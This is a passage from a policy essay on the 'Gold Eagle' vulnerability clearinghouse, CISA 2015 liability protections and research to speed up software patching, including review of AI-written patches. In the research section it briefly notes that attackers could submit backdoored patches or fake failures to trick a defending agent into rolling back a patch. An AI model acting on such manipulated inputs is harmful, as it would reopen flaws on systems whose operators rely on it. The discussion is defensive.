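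Moussouris also warns that a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract spies and criminals, who could break into one database instead of a thousand software projects. In July the White House official said that Gold Eagle's administrators were building a way to distribute reports of flaws without leaking them. This addresses the risk of distributing the reports more than the risk of storing them. The clearinghouse could store working exploits separately from the reports and delete them once the maintainer has a copy. It could also limit how many unreviewed reports it holds, which would require enough analysts to keep up with new submissions.

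The clearinghouse cannot force anyone to fix a flaw. The order describes it as a voluntary collaboration, and officials have not claimed any other power. Relying on cooperation is reasonable for volunteer maintainers, because a legal deadline would not give them more time and might cause some to quit. It is harder to defend for a company that sells software to hospitals. Federal agencies could at least require their own suppliers to respond to Gold Eagle within a set time.

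The administration also did not announce any pay for maintainers. The White House says the partners built Gold Eagle with the government's existing authorities and resources. In the example, closing the gap of 180 repairs a week would take 1,800 hours of work a week, or about 45 full-time engineers. At $200,000 each, they would cost $9 million a year. The true number could be much higher or lower, and new engineers would need time to learn each project's code. But even several times $9 million would be small compared with the $1 billion that OpenAI has committed to its programme for defenders.

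The clearinghouse also aims to stop people from searching the same software twice. Moussouris doubts this will work beyond its participants, because researchers around the world will search whatever they like. She thinks coordinating the government's own searches is a more realistic goal.

### The information-sharing law of 2015

A bank takes a legal risk when it reports a flaw. Pape (2026), in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that a customer could use a bank's submission to Gold Eagle in a lawsuit, or a regulator could ask why the bank was running unsafe software.

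The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces this risk. People often call it CISA 2015, although it is separate from the agency of that name. It lets companies share information about threats and defences with the government and with one another. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists the main protections:

- Nobody can hold a company liable for sharing that follows the Act's rules.
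- Companies that exchange the information do not violate antitrust law by doing so.
- A company that shares information with the federal government keeps its attorney-client privilege and its rights in proprietary information.
- Federal, state and local regulators may not use the shared information for regulation or enforcement.
- The public cannot obtain it through a freedom-of-information request.

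In return, the company must remove personal information before sharing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). The Act protects the sharing, but probably not what the bank did beforehand. If a regulator found the unsafe program during an ordinary inspection, the bank might still be held responsible for it. Wiley Rein advises companies to check that their part in Gold Eagle qualifies for protection.

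Congress passed the Act for a ten-year term and has since renewed it only for short periods. It lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025, and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026. It was next due to expire on 30 September 2026. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* that a temporary funding bill extended it to 11 December. The Act was still in force at the start of December.

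If it lapses again, companies keep their protection for anything they shared before the expiry date, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. The bank would be protected for a report it filed on 10 December but not for one it filed on 12 December. The government could write some protections into Gold Eagle's terms of participation, as Wiley Rein suggests. But a customer who had not signed those terms could still sue the bank.

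It is unclear how much damage a lapse does. The White House official said that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without the Act, and the Congressional Research Service warns that companies may become less willing to share. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" so far. But his members were already used to sharing, and the lapses were short, so his observation is weak evidence about the effect of a permanent expiry. He also thinks uncertainty about the Act may have discouraged other organisations from starting to share. That would hurt Gold Eagle most, because a new clearinghouse needs new participants.

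A ten-year extension has support in both parties. Section 1706 of the House's annual defence bill would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House passed the bill in July, but the Senate's version stalled over unrelated disputes. Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has separately blocked any long renewal. He wants it to bar federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

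*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, so Paul will lose the chair in January. That improves the prospects for renewal in 2027 but comes too late for the 11 December deadline. A renewal should also cover the industrial control systems that run waterworks and power plants. These are among the hardest systems to patch, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Act's definitions do not explicitly include them.

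### Research that would speed up repair

The National Academies observe that AI can speed up attackers' work more easily than it can speed up patching, which requires coordination between teams and care to avoid unintended consequences. Research should aim to make repairs easier, installation safer and new flaws rarer, and to protect systems that can't be patched right away.

AI-written patches are the obvious place to start. In the expert reviews that followed DARPA's competition, between 16% and 38% of such patches were wrong despite passing automatic checks. Suppose an agent drafts a patch for every flaw in the example, and a maintainer spends two hours reviewing each patch and ten more redoing each wrong one by hand. If 20% are wrong, the average repair takes four hours, so the maintainers' 1,200 weekly hours cover all 300 flaws. If 38% are wrong, they can repair only about 207, and the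 backlog keeps growing.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer catches every bad patch, so researchers should study what evidence helps a reviewer judge a patch quickly and correctly. An agent could supply a test that fails before the repair and passes afterwards, or compare how the old and new versions handle thousands of ordinary files. Studies should count the reviewers' hours and the bad patches they miss. The patches under review should include deliberately harmful ones, because an attacker could report a real flaw to the clearinghouse and attach a repair that contains a backdoor.

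A correct patch can still break the system that receives it. If an update causes a failure on one machine in 200, a small hospital that tests it on ten machines has only about a 5% chance of seeing the problem before installing it everywhere. A 95% chance would require about 600 test machines. Sixty hospitals with ten test machines each could reach that number by pooling their results, if their systems were similar enough. A shared testbed or Gold Eagle itself could collect the results, and researchers could work out which differences between hospitals matter.

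Hospitals would install patches sooner if they could undo them reliably. Rollback, which means returning a machine to its earlier version, is simple for a program that stores nothing but much harder for a database that has saved patient records in a new format since the update. Rolling back also reopens the original flaw, so an attacker might fake a failure to make a defending agent remove a patch. An agent needs to learn when to roll back, when to isolate the machine and when to call a person. Researchers can test these decisions on emulated networks without risk to patients.

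Rewriting old code in a memory-safe language, such as Rust, could remove flaws before anyone reports them. These languages prevent most of the memory errors found in C programs. If half of the 300 weekly flaws in the example were memory errors, and rewriting the most exposed programs eliminated two thirds of them, maintainers would receive 200 flaws a week. The backlog after 12 weeks would be 960 instead of 2,160.

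AI could make such rewriting affordable, but a translation can introduce new errors or lose behaviour that users depend on. Researchers could run the old and new versions on the same inputs and investigate every difference. Small programs that read untrusted files are the best candidates, because attackers can reach them easily and testers can check them thoroughly. The existing maintainers also have to agree to work in the new language, or the rewritten program will soon have no maintainers.

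Some systems cannot be patched for months, or ever. A waterworks, for example, may depend on a pump controller whose maker has gone out of business. It could put a filter in front of the controller that allows only the commands its staff normally use. An agent could draft the filter from a flaw report within hours. An attacking agent could then look for variations of the attack that get through, while the operators check that ordinary commands still work. Researchers also need operators' help to include rare emergencies in the test, because a filter based on one month of ordinary traffic might block a command that staff use only during a flood.
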